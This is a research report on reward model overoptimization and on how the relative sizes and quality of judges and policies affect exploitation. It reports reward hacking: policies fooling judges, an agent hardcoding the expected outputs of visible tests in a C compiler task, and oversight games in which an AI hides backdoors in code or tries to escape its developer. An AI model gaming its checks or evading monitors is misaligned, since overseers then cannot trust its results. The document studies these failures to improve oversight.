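Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The policy serves as its own reward model, because an answer's implied score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training.

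Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of penalty for drifting from the starting model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as its drift, measured by KL distance, grew. With weak penalties, policies often did best after training on a quarter of the data.

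The reinforcement learning law fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fit about equally well, so the data do not favour either form. *RePO* (2025) extends the fit to a method without a reference model by replacing d with the average difference in implied score between preferred and rejected answers.

Overoptimization can still happen without a separate reward model, because the comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C. Raters preferred A to B once and B to A once, and never rated C. The training loss is lowest when A and B are equally probable. This is true if each has a probability of one half, but also if the policy always answers C, since A and B then both have a probability of zero.

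The smallest policy drifted furthest, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The largest policy's performance declined less, and hardly at all under IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size barely mattered, but they kept the reward model fixed. In DPO and its relatives, enlarging the policy also enlarges the implied reward model, so both results fit the idea that the size of the model supplying the reward matters most. Smaller policies also relied more on simple cues such as length.

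### Adding comparisons and repeating the process

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives its square-root-of-logarithm rule for comparisons from a theoretical model that also implies a limit on useful optimisation. Once the KL distance exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further optimisation cannot raise the largest possible gain. A developer who collects more comparisons should therefore also allow more optimisation. The paper's upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons justify roughly three to ten times as many best-of-n candidates.

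The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of three sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The predicted dependence on data held for all three proxy sizes, though the fit was slightly looser with noisy labels. The researchers also approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers they had already sampled, instead of training a policy.

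Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model as the policy changes, as Meta did for Llama 2. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward is higher by βd log k than with a single reward model. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

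Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In each round they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. After one round, gold reward became negative beyond a KL distance of about 200, while in the fourth round it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the larger proxies did better throughout.

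The most reliable version restarted the policy from its original weights in every round, but the formula assumes that the policy continues from where the previous round ended. When Wolf and colleagues let it continue, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a newly trained reward model. The formula may therefore overstate what a developer gains by retraining the reward model partway through a run.

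## Varying the sizes of policy and judge together

Gao and colleagues tried many sizes of reward model but only two sizes of policy. Raychev and colleagues tried several sizes of both, using models from the Qwen3 family. Their policies, which learned to write short stories, had 0.6, 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters, and their judges had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion.

The judges' labels came indirectly from Reddit votes. The researchers paired stories that people had written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs and used it as the gold evaluator. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. It then labelled another 21,827 pairs, and the smaller judges trained on those labels.

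Each judge had two versions. The answer-only version learned by imitation to name the better story immediately. The reasoning version wrote out its reasoning first and was trained using GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts.

The policies trained with an online form of DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy at every step. The policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair twice, in opposite orders, to cancel any preference for the story it read first. If the verdicts conflicted, the trainer discarded the pair. Most runs lasted about 460 steps.

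The researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories every ten steps, and the gold evaluator compared samples from different runs. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Each score below is the average of a run's five highest ratings.

### Gains from larger judges and larger policies

Raychev and colleagues tested eight combinations of sizes with each kind of judge. These four include all the largest models:

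| Policy | Judge | Score with answer-only judge | Score with reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

When an answer-only judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, enlarging the judge to 14 billion added 163 points, while doubling the policy instead added 178. The gains from enlarging the judge were uneven, with 46 points from the step from 4 to 8 billion and another 117 from the step from 8 to 14 billion, when the judge was already larger than the policy. Among reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion parameters did best.

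Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 results, in which each doubling of a model's size adds a fixed number of points. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size adds 176 points and doubling the judge's adds 136. With reasoning judges, the gains are 119 and 116. A lead of 176 points means winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 136 means winning 69%. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in scores, but it has six constants for 16 results and its typical error is 51 points. Raychev and colleagues warn that these gains describe their own runs and are not a rule for allocating compute.

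In Hou and colleagues' earlier experiments, the benefit of a larger reward model shrank from 1.6 benchmark points with four sampled answers per prompt to 0.8 with 16.

Larger policies peaked earlier when trained with a reasoning judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies reached their best ratings near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130, after which their ratings fell. The 8-billion-parameter policy still had the highest peak. With a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, it kept improving until step 450.

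Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not test this explanation. Other experiments, including those of Gao and colleagues, have found that policy size has little effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against one weak judge. They measured the share of a policy's newly earned credit from this judge that three stronger judges all rejected. The share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

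### More accurate judges that train worse policies

The reasoning judges were more accurate on stories written by people, but policies trained by answer-only judges peaked an average of 126 points higher. Only the smallest policy did better under a reasoning judge. Between their peak and the end of training, policies lost an average of 60 points under answer-only judges and 130 under reasoning judges.

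In one run, the policy and its reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings come from separate sets of comparisons, so only changes within each are meaningful. This is overoptimization as Gao and colleagues described it, with a judge in place of a reward model.

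Accuracy was also a poor guide to how long to train a judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. But the 250-step version produced the better policy, so the last 50 steps used compute and made the judge less useful.

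One possible reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while some mistakes change the policy much more than others. The judge also affects which pairs the trainer keeps, which the accuracy test doesn't measure. Raychev and colleagues offer this explanation but didn't measure it. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods.

The gold evaluator is another reason to doubt these results. A different judge, also from the Qwen3 family, compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run and preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, barely more than half. A policy could also get a high gold rating with very repetitive writing. At the peak of the run with an answer-only judge and policy of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the policy's stories had the same opening line.

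### Comparing the runs at equal compute

Raychev and colleagues did not compare their runs at equal compute, so the comparison below was calculated for this report using their settings and scores. As before, it counts 2N operations per token for a forward pass and 6N for training.

Let the policy have P parameters, the judge R parameters and each story T tokens. For one pair of stories, the operations are:

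- Writing both stories: 4PT
- Running the reference model over them: 4PT
- Updating the policy: 12PT
- Judging both stories in both orders, with an answer-only judge: 8RT

The total is 20PT + 8RT. This leaves out the prompts and assumes that the policy trains on every pair, although the trainer discards some.

With stories of 1,000 tokens, a policy of 8 billion parameters and a judge of 4 billion need 160 + 32 = 192 trillion operations per pair. A policy of 4 billion and a judge of 14 billion need the same total, 80 + 112. The judge uses 17% of the compute in the first split and 58% in the second, where the ratio of judge size to policy size is seven times as high. The first policy scored 1,645 and the second 1,630. A 15-point difference means that the higher-scoring policy would win about 52% of comparisons, so one run of each doesn't show that either split is better.

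The fitted formula allows a guess at the best split. If x is the judge's share of a fixed total, the policy's size is proportional to 1 − x and the judge's size to x. With answer-only judges, the score is then

constant + 176 log₂(1 − x) + 136 log₂ x

This is highest when x = 136/(176 + 136), or about 44%. An answer-only judge needs fewer operations per parameter than the policy, so with 44% of the compute it can be 1.9 times the policy's size. With 192 trillion operations per pair, the policy would have about 5.4 billion parameters and the judge about 10.5 billion.

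This optimum is not precise. The formula predicts that the small policy with the large judge should beat the other pairing by 70 points, but it finished 15 points behind. Any judge share between about 22% and 67%, meaning a judge 0.7 to 5 times the policy's size, has a predicted score within 51 points of the best, which is no more than the formula's typical error. The formula adds 312 points when both models double in size, so a developer who chose either end of that range could make up the loss with about 12% more compute.

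The individual runs don't show that 44% is the best share either. The policy of 4 billion parameters with a judge of 8 billion used that split, at 144 trillion operations per pair. Scaled up to 192 trillion at the formula's rate, it would score about 1,640, the same as the other two. The policy and judge of 4 billion parameters each had a judge share of 29% and, scaled up in the same way, would score about 1,710. The best share could therefore be well below 44%.

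### Counting judge training, long reasoning and later use

The calculation so far covers only the policy's training loop and leaves out the compute used to train the judge. An answer-only judge trains on 21,827 pairs in both orders, and a 460-step run uses about 88,000 pairs from the policy. If the stories are equally long and the judge sees each example once, training the judge adds about 6RT per pair in the policy's run, which brings the judge's total to about 14RT per pair.

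Reasoning also adds operations. A judge needs 12RT per pair if it writes as many tokens as one story contains before each verdict, and 48RT if it writes ten times as many. Liu and colleagues trained judges with 8 billion parameters whose reasoning averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens, depending on the effort each judge had learned to use. Training a reasoning judge with GRPO for 300 steps adds roughly 11.5RT if its reasoning is as long as one story.

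| What the budget includes | Policy, per pair | Judge, per pair | Best size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judge | 20PT | 8RT | 1.9 |
| Answer-only judge and its training | 20PT | 14RT | 1.1 |
| Answer-only judge, its training and later use of the policy | 60PT | 14RT | 3.3 |
| Reasoning judge that writes one story's length | 20PT | 12RT | 1.6 |
| The same reasoning judge and its training | 20PT | 23.5RT | 0.8 |
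| Reasoning judge that writes ten times as much | 20PT | 48RT | 0.4 |

The row with later use assumes that the policy writes ten tokens for users for every token it wrote in training. Across the table, the best size ratio varies eightfold, while the judge's best share of compute stays at 44% for answer-only judges and 49% for reasoning judges. The share is steady because the formula gives a fixed number of points per doubling, however many operations each doubling takes. A judge that needs more operations per parameter should therefore be smaller, with the same share of the budget. A developer using these results would do better to start from a share of compute than from a size ratio.

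Counting the judge's training also makes the two equal pairings differ in compute. The small policy with the large judge needs 27% more than the large policy with the small judge. But the small policy needs only half as many operations for each token it writes for users, so the totals are equal once it has written about four tokens for users for each token it wrote in training. For a widely used model, using the larger judge therefore takes less total compute to reach the same score.

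Among reasoning judges, a small policy with a larger judge also did well. A 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 86 points more than the reverse pairing. It also used less compute over a full run, unless the judge's reasoning was more than three times as long as a story. But when the reasoning was one story long, the larger policy needed only about a third as much compute to reach its best rating, because it peaked early. A developer who could recognise that peak might accept the lower score to save compute.

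These calculations have the same weaknesses as the experiment. For each kind of judge, Raychev and colleagues tested eight of the 20 possible combinations of policy and judge sizes, and in every one at least one of the two models had 4 billion parameters. They never trained the 8-billion-parameter policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge, for example, so their results don't show whether a larger policy needs a larger judge. Using the formula means assuming that it does not, because doubling the judge's size adds the same number of points at every policy size.

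Raychev and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so their error ranges cover only chance variation in the comparisons between stories, not differences between training runs. Those differences can be large. Wang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the same 7-billion-parameter judge four times and recorded when the judge's acceptance of wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%. This happened at step 51 in one run and around step 90 in two others, while the fourth had not reached that point after 150 steps.

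The choice of gold evaluator may favour large judges. The evaluator is a larger model from the same family, and a judge with 14 billion parameters may resemble it more closely than one with 4 billion does, including in its mistakes. This resemblance could account for some of the 136 points per doubling. The gold evaluator also selected the five best ratings in each run, which a developer without one could not do.

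Training length and other settings could change the ranking too. The best runs peaked between steps 420 and 460, so some of them might have kept improving with more training. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting policy raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122 without using more compute. The main runs used one value between the stronger and weaker penalties. A developer might gain more by tuning this penalty than by shifting compute between the two models.

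### Fixing the total training compute

Wilhelm and Kao aimed to hold total training compute roughly constant. They split it into search (writing answers), learning (updating the policy) and reward (running any reward model).

The policies had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, writing two answers to each. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Under the fixed budget, a setting that allowed 100 training steps for the smallest policy allowed 50 for the middle one and 21 for the largest.

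Wilhelm and Kao compared several sources of reward for the policy with 3 billion parameters. Three were rules that checked the final answer, two of which also gave credit for format or for coming close. Another was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It had 7 billion parameters, making it 2.3 times the size of the policy. With the rules, the run that earned the most reward used about 72% of its compute for learning, compared with about 44% with the process reward model.

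Learning's share of compute falls when the overseer is large mostly because the overseer's own compute is added to the total, so the fall gives little reason to update the policy less. In Wilhelm and Kao's accounting, LoRA reduces the update from six operations per parameter per token to about 5.1. Writing takes two, so learning is 5.1/7.1 of the total, or 72%. Running a reward model 2.3 times the policy's size adds about 4.7, which lowers learning's share to 5.1/11.8, or 43%, even if the policy writes and learns exactly as before. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the lower share does not mean that process reward models require less learning.

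Their results also did not show that the update fraction predicts success. In the experiments that varied policy size, they fitted several curves relating reward to this fraction and tested them on runs left out of the fit. Predicting the same average reward for every run was more accurate than any of the curves.

The reward model made little difference to final accuracy. On two sets of 250 mathematics problems, the best policy trained with the process reward model averaged 0.714, and the best one trained with the simplest rule averaged 0.708. The gap is three problems in 500, and chance alone would shift either score by about ten. A separate judge of reasoning quality gave its highest score, 0.780, to a policy trained with the partial-credit rule. The best policy trained with the process reward model scored 0.761.

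By the same arithmetic, the process reward model used about 40% of the compute and brought no measurable gain over a rule that needed almost none. The comparison may even have favoured the reward model, because the runs with it may have used more compute in total. Wilhelm and Kao's published schedule shortens training for larger policies but includes no adjustment for adding a reward model.

A developer who has the correct answers should probably give a learned overseer very little compute. Raychev and colleagues' policies wrote stories, which have no correct answers, and a judge given more than half of the compute did as well as one given a sixth. Wilhelm and Kao's main experiments used only one size of process reward model, so they can't show whether a smaller one would have done as well and left more of the budget for the policy.

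## Does exploitation depend on the capability gap or on the overseer alone?

A developer who enlarges the policy needs to know whether the overseer must grow with it. If exploitation depends on the capability gap between the two, an overseer that was good enough for a small policy may fail with a larger one, so it needs a steady share of the growing budget. If exploitation depends mostly on the overseer's quality, the same overseer can serve policies of many sizes, and its share can shrink as the policy grows.

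### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out the gap account mathematically. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an untrusted model, and give both sides Elo ratings, as in chess. If the untrusted model's rating is D points higher, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

At equal ratings each side wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

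Engels and colleagues distinguish skill at one game from general capability, which they measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. They assume that game ratings are flat below some level of general capability, where models cannot play the game, then rise in a straight line until models play as well as the game allows, and then become flat again. They first checked this on a counting game with a known perfect strategy. Ratings roughly followed the expected shape and levelled off once models had found the strategy.

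They then tested four games closer to real oversight:

- **Mafia:** five villagers, who act as the overseers, talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the overseer decides which is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** the untrusted model hides a fault in a working program, and the overseer inspects the code.
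- **Wargames:** in a role-played story, an AI tries to escape from the company developing it while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides the outcome.

In Mafia, both sides improved with general capability, and the overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the untrusted side improved faster, but only because more capable models wrote working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no harder to detect than the working ones from less capable models. In Debate and Wargames, general capability helped the overseer and made almost no difference to the untrusted side.

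The capability gap alone determines the odds only when both lines have the same slope. Where the untrusted side's line is nearly flat, the overseer's chance of winning under the formula depends almost entirely on the overseer's own capability. Two of the four games therefore fit the idea that exploitation depends on the overseer alone, even though Engels and colleagues designed their model around the gap.

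"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when an untrusted model is 400 Elo points above its overseer in general capability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

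### Overseeing in several steps

These estimates assume that developers use nested oversight where it helps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of general capability adds one point of skill at the game for either side. The untrusted model is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, but at equal capability the overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game. If the capability gap is divided into n equal steps, the untrusted side's lead at each step is 1,000/n − 600 points.

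| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 88% | 61% |
| 6 | 92% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |

Adding a step makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the overall chance of success for 1 to 20 steps and chose the number with the highest. Nesting helps only if the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. If it favours neither side, a single step is best, and in this example it would succeed 0.3% of the time.

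The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes a model that passes oversight can be trusted to oversee the next one. It also leaves out the compute needed to train and run the intermediate models, which could be most of the overseer's share in a six-step plan.

To turn an Elo gap into a compute ratio, a developer would need to know how many points of general capability a model gains when its size doubles, how steeply each side's skill at the task rises with those points, and how many tokens each side processes. Engels and colleagues measured only the second of these. If doubling a model's size added 100 points, a 400-point gap would correspond to a model 16 times as large, but if it added 50 points, the model would be 256 times as large. The gain per doubling probably also varies, since a newer model can outrank an older one of the same size. Raychev and colleagues' figure of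 176 points per doubling can't be used here because it comes from comparing stories by trained policies, not general capability.

Engels and colleagues also prompted models to play their roles, and no model learned from its games. In reinforcement learning, a policy makes thousands of attempts against the same overseer.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang tested the gap account under those conditions in 12 pairings of a frozen judge with a policy of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the policy.

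Wang measures a judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judging gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 on answers from the starting policies.

To measure exploitation, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of the starting policy's correct answers. At that threshold the judge also accepts some share f₀ of wrong answers. If training raises this share to f, the fooled fraction is

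(f − f₀)/(1 − f₀)

A fooled fraction of 0 means the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start of training, and 1 means it accepts them all. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 86% late in training, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.81. The depth of exploitation is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

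Across the 12 pairings, depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, so policies tended to exploit better judges less deeply. The 95% interval, from −0.94 to −0.14, is wide but excludes zero. Wang also calculated a capability gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy. The gap's correlation with depth was only −0.30, and the interval includes zero.

| Policy | Judge | Size ratio | AUC | Step at which fooled fraction reaches 0.5 | Depth |
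|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 4.9 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.0 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 15.5 | 0.885 | about 190 (estimated) | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 16.4 | 0.842 | 44 | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 14.9 | 0.829 | 25 | 0.85 |

Wang planned the comparison between the top two rows as a test of the gap account. The Qwen 3B judge is larger relative to its policy than the Qwen 7B judge is, and it also has a larger lead in measured skill, so it should take at least as long to exploit if the gap account is right. But its policy exploited it 3.5 times sooner and about twice as deeply. The other planned comparison, between the Qwen 1.5B judge with the smaller policy and the Qwen 3B judge with the larger one, had the same outcome.

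The factor of 3.5 depends partly on the choice of threshold, because exploitation of the Qwen 7B judge levelled off just below 0.5. At a fooled fraction of 0.3, the factor was 2.6.

The overseer's share of compute did not predict exploitation either. These runs had no reference pass, so under the counting rule, a judge that reads each answer once uses about 61% of the compute in the first row and 55% in the second. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters would each use about 80% with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, yet depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Replacing the OLMo-2 judge with the Qwen judge of the same size lowers depth by 0.48 without using more compute. This reduction is slightly larger than the one from enlarging the Qwen judge from 3 to 7 billion parameters.

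AUC also predicts exploitation depth only roughly. The Llama 8B and Qwen 3B judges had almost the same AUC on the smaller policy's answers, but the policy exploited the Qwen judge more deeply. Wang fitted a line relating AUC to depth on eight pairings, then trained the smaller policy against three new judges. The line's predictions put the three judges in the correct order and were off by an average of 0.095 in depth. A random ordering of three judges would be correct one time in six.

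### Why twelve pairings cannot settle it

Wang's results count against a simple version of the gap account, but they cannot statistically distinguish it from the view that exploitation depends on the overseer alone. Wang defined the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. Accuracy is constant for a given policy, so ranking judges by gap gives the same order as ranking them by AUC. Only comparisons between policies can distinguish the two accounts, and there were only two policies. The interval for the difference between the gap's and the AUC's correlations with depth runs from −0.95 to 0.00.

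Four judges oversaw both policies, so their results show the effect of policy size more directly. All four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, and the gap was smaller too, so both measures predicted that the larger policy would exploit them more deeply. But its exploitation was slightly or clearly shallower with three of the judges. With the fourth it was 0.04 deeper, and that difference disappeared when Wang corrected for errors in extracting final answers. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a policy's size had little effect on overoptimization.

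A judge much less capable than its policy would be a harder test. Wang's only judge smaller than its policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved problems about as well as the policy did. It reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at step 18 and was fooled to a depth of 0.98, compared with step 17 and 0.97 for the Qwen 1.5B judge. Neither judge could have been fooled much more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that weakening a judge already less capable than its policy speeds up exploitation, but weakening the judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap, so the result fits either account.

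The experiments also used small policies, one kind of problem and judges that answered in a single word. The results give developers good reason to compare judges of the same size before spending compute on a larger one, but much less reason to expect a judge to keep working when the policy becomes far more capable than the judge.

### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested three sizes of policy under one weak judge, and also compared that judge with a stronger one using the 7-billion-parameter policy. Both judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met the criteria in a rubric. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

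Under the weak judge, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. A 9-percentage-point improvement in medical agreement was therefore associated with about two-thirds less exploitation by the end of training.

An outside medical test, HealthBench, showed the same difference. The policy trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained under the strong judge improved for longer and kept almost all of its gain.

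Size would have been a poor basis for choosing between the candidate judges. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90% of medical verdicts, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62%, because in 37% of its verdicts it gave credit that the panel would have refused.

Under the weak judge, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies still received higher scores from the panel than the smallest one, even though the share of undeserved new credit grew by about as much as it did for the smallest. The compute spent on enlarging the policy was therefore not wasted, but it did not make the weak judge any safer.

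A better judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's on 78% when they compared the answers without it. Training had made answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Using more compute to apply such a rubric correctly would not fix this.

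Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect exploitation without a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable the same answers would be without it. This probability rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. In training with the weak judge, it peaked midway, close to when the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's own scores gave no indication that training should stop. A developer with only a weak judge can at least use this signal to avoid spending compute on the part of training that makes the policy worse.

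### Errors that a policy can learn to use

Judges with the same error rate can differ in how much they mislead a policy. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the mildest case, in which errors are random. They trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the same kind of grade-school problems that Wang used. An exact checker marked each answer, and the researchers then reversed some marks at random. They varied the false positive and false negative rates from 0% to 50% and had the policy write 8, 16 or 32 answers per problem.

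Random errors by the checker reduce how much more correct answers earn than wrong ones. If the checker rejects a share p of correct answers and accepts a share x of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 1 − p on average and a wrong one earns x, so correct answers still earn more as long as p + x < 1. The policy can't learn a way to exploit the checker, because no kind of wrong answer earns more than any other.

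More answers per problem partly made up for the noise. According to the fitted formula, doubling the number of answers added 3.4 percentage points of accuracy for the larger policy and 6.2 for the smaller. In a separate test, the larger policy did better with 64 answers and a checker with error rates of 30% than with 4 answers and a perfect checker. But Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that extra compute cannot fully replace a good checker, because the gains shrink and large error rates leave a lasting gap.

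Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much a better overseer helps. If a perfect overseer used as much compute as the policy, a developer could spend the same budget on either 16 answers per problem with perfect marks or 32 with noisy marks that used no compute. If the noisy marks were wrong for 40% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, the larger policy would do about 14 points better with the perfect overseer. If both error rates were 30%, it would do about 2 points worse.

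The formula is too imprecise to give an exact break-even point. It is based on one run per setting and predicts that moderate noise improves accuracy, which may be an accident of the fit. The researchers also conclude that rejecting correct answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones, but the published formulas don't clearly support this. In those formulas, the two kinds of error have nearly the same effect on the larger policy, and accepting wrong answers does more harm to the smaller one.

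Real judges make consistent errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares consistent and random errors on a task whose true reward can be computed exactly. A program allows or blocks an action according to fixed rules, and the policy has to explain which facts about the action led to the decision. The researchers could check every possible case, so they knew which facts mattered. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against several faulty versions of the true reward.

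One faulty proxy reward checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite almost every fact. In one explanation it listed eight facts when three decided the case. The proxy reward reached 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87.

Another faulty reward checked only whether the policy named the right decision. Nearly every answer did, so all the answers in a group usually got the same score, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. This reward was no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad ones, but the policy did not learn to exploit it. Random errors slowed learning, and using a language model as a judge did no measurable harm.

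Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which of these outcomes would occur from three measurements of each faulty reward: how often it preferred the worse of two explanations, whether it tended to score too high or too low, and how often its scores reached their maximum in a short trial. Among rewards with the same rate of wrong preferences, those that scored too high did more damage. This difference recurred with other models and settings, but its size varied. The researchers kept the policy's size fixed in the main comparison, so these large differences in exploitation came from the overseer.

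An overseer can score well on a fixed test and still have faults that a policy can exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check mathematical answers, and it did well on such a test. But after about 450 training iterations, the reward it gave the policy diverged sharply from the reward GPT-4o would have given, and training later collapsed. The same model without fine-tuning did not fail in this way. Wang notes that the link between AUC and exploitation may therefore hold only for judges that have not been fine-tuned for the task.

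The effect of extra policy compute also depends on the kind of error the judge makes. Writing more answers averages out random errors, but if the judge has a consistent blind spot, more training gives the policy more opportunities to find it. Before a large run, a developer could do a small test for such a blind spot by checking whether the judge errs much more often on one kind of answer than on others.

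### When a more capable policy exploits less

Experiments with reinforcement learning agents in 2022 suggested that more capable policies are more likely to exploit a flawed reward. The researchers varied the agents' model size, training time, action precision and observation quality. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Sometimes agents abruptly switched to a different behaviour once they passed some level of capability. Wang points out that a test with two policy sizes cannot rule out such a threshold.

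Coding agents have shown the opposite trend. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. A database, for instance, might pass separate visible tests for joining tables and grouping rows, then fail a hidden test that did both in one query. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

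Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, passed more of the hidden ones. The overseer was the same set of tests for every model, so more capable models had a smaller difference between their visible and hidden pass rates even though their overseer was weaker relative to them. Even the strongest models passed a smaller share of the hidden tests than of the visible ones.

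Part of this trend follows from how the benchmark measures exploitation. Once every model passes the visible tests, the difference between visible and hidden pass rates depends only on the hidden tests, which more capable models pass more often. Most failures were features that worked alone but not together, and deliberate tricks were rare. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table, then passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones.

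The two trends are compatible if capability helps a policy both find flaws in its reward and earn that reward by doing the task properly. In *SpecBench*, good programs pass the visible tests, so a capable model has less need for a shortcut. In a task where the flawed reward is higher for bad behaviour than for good, extra capability may only help the policy exploit the flaw. This explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' results, in which policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earned any reward.

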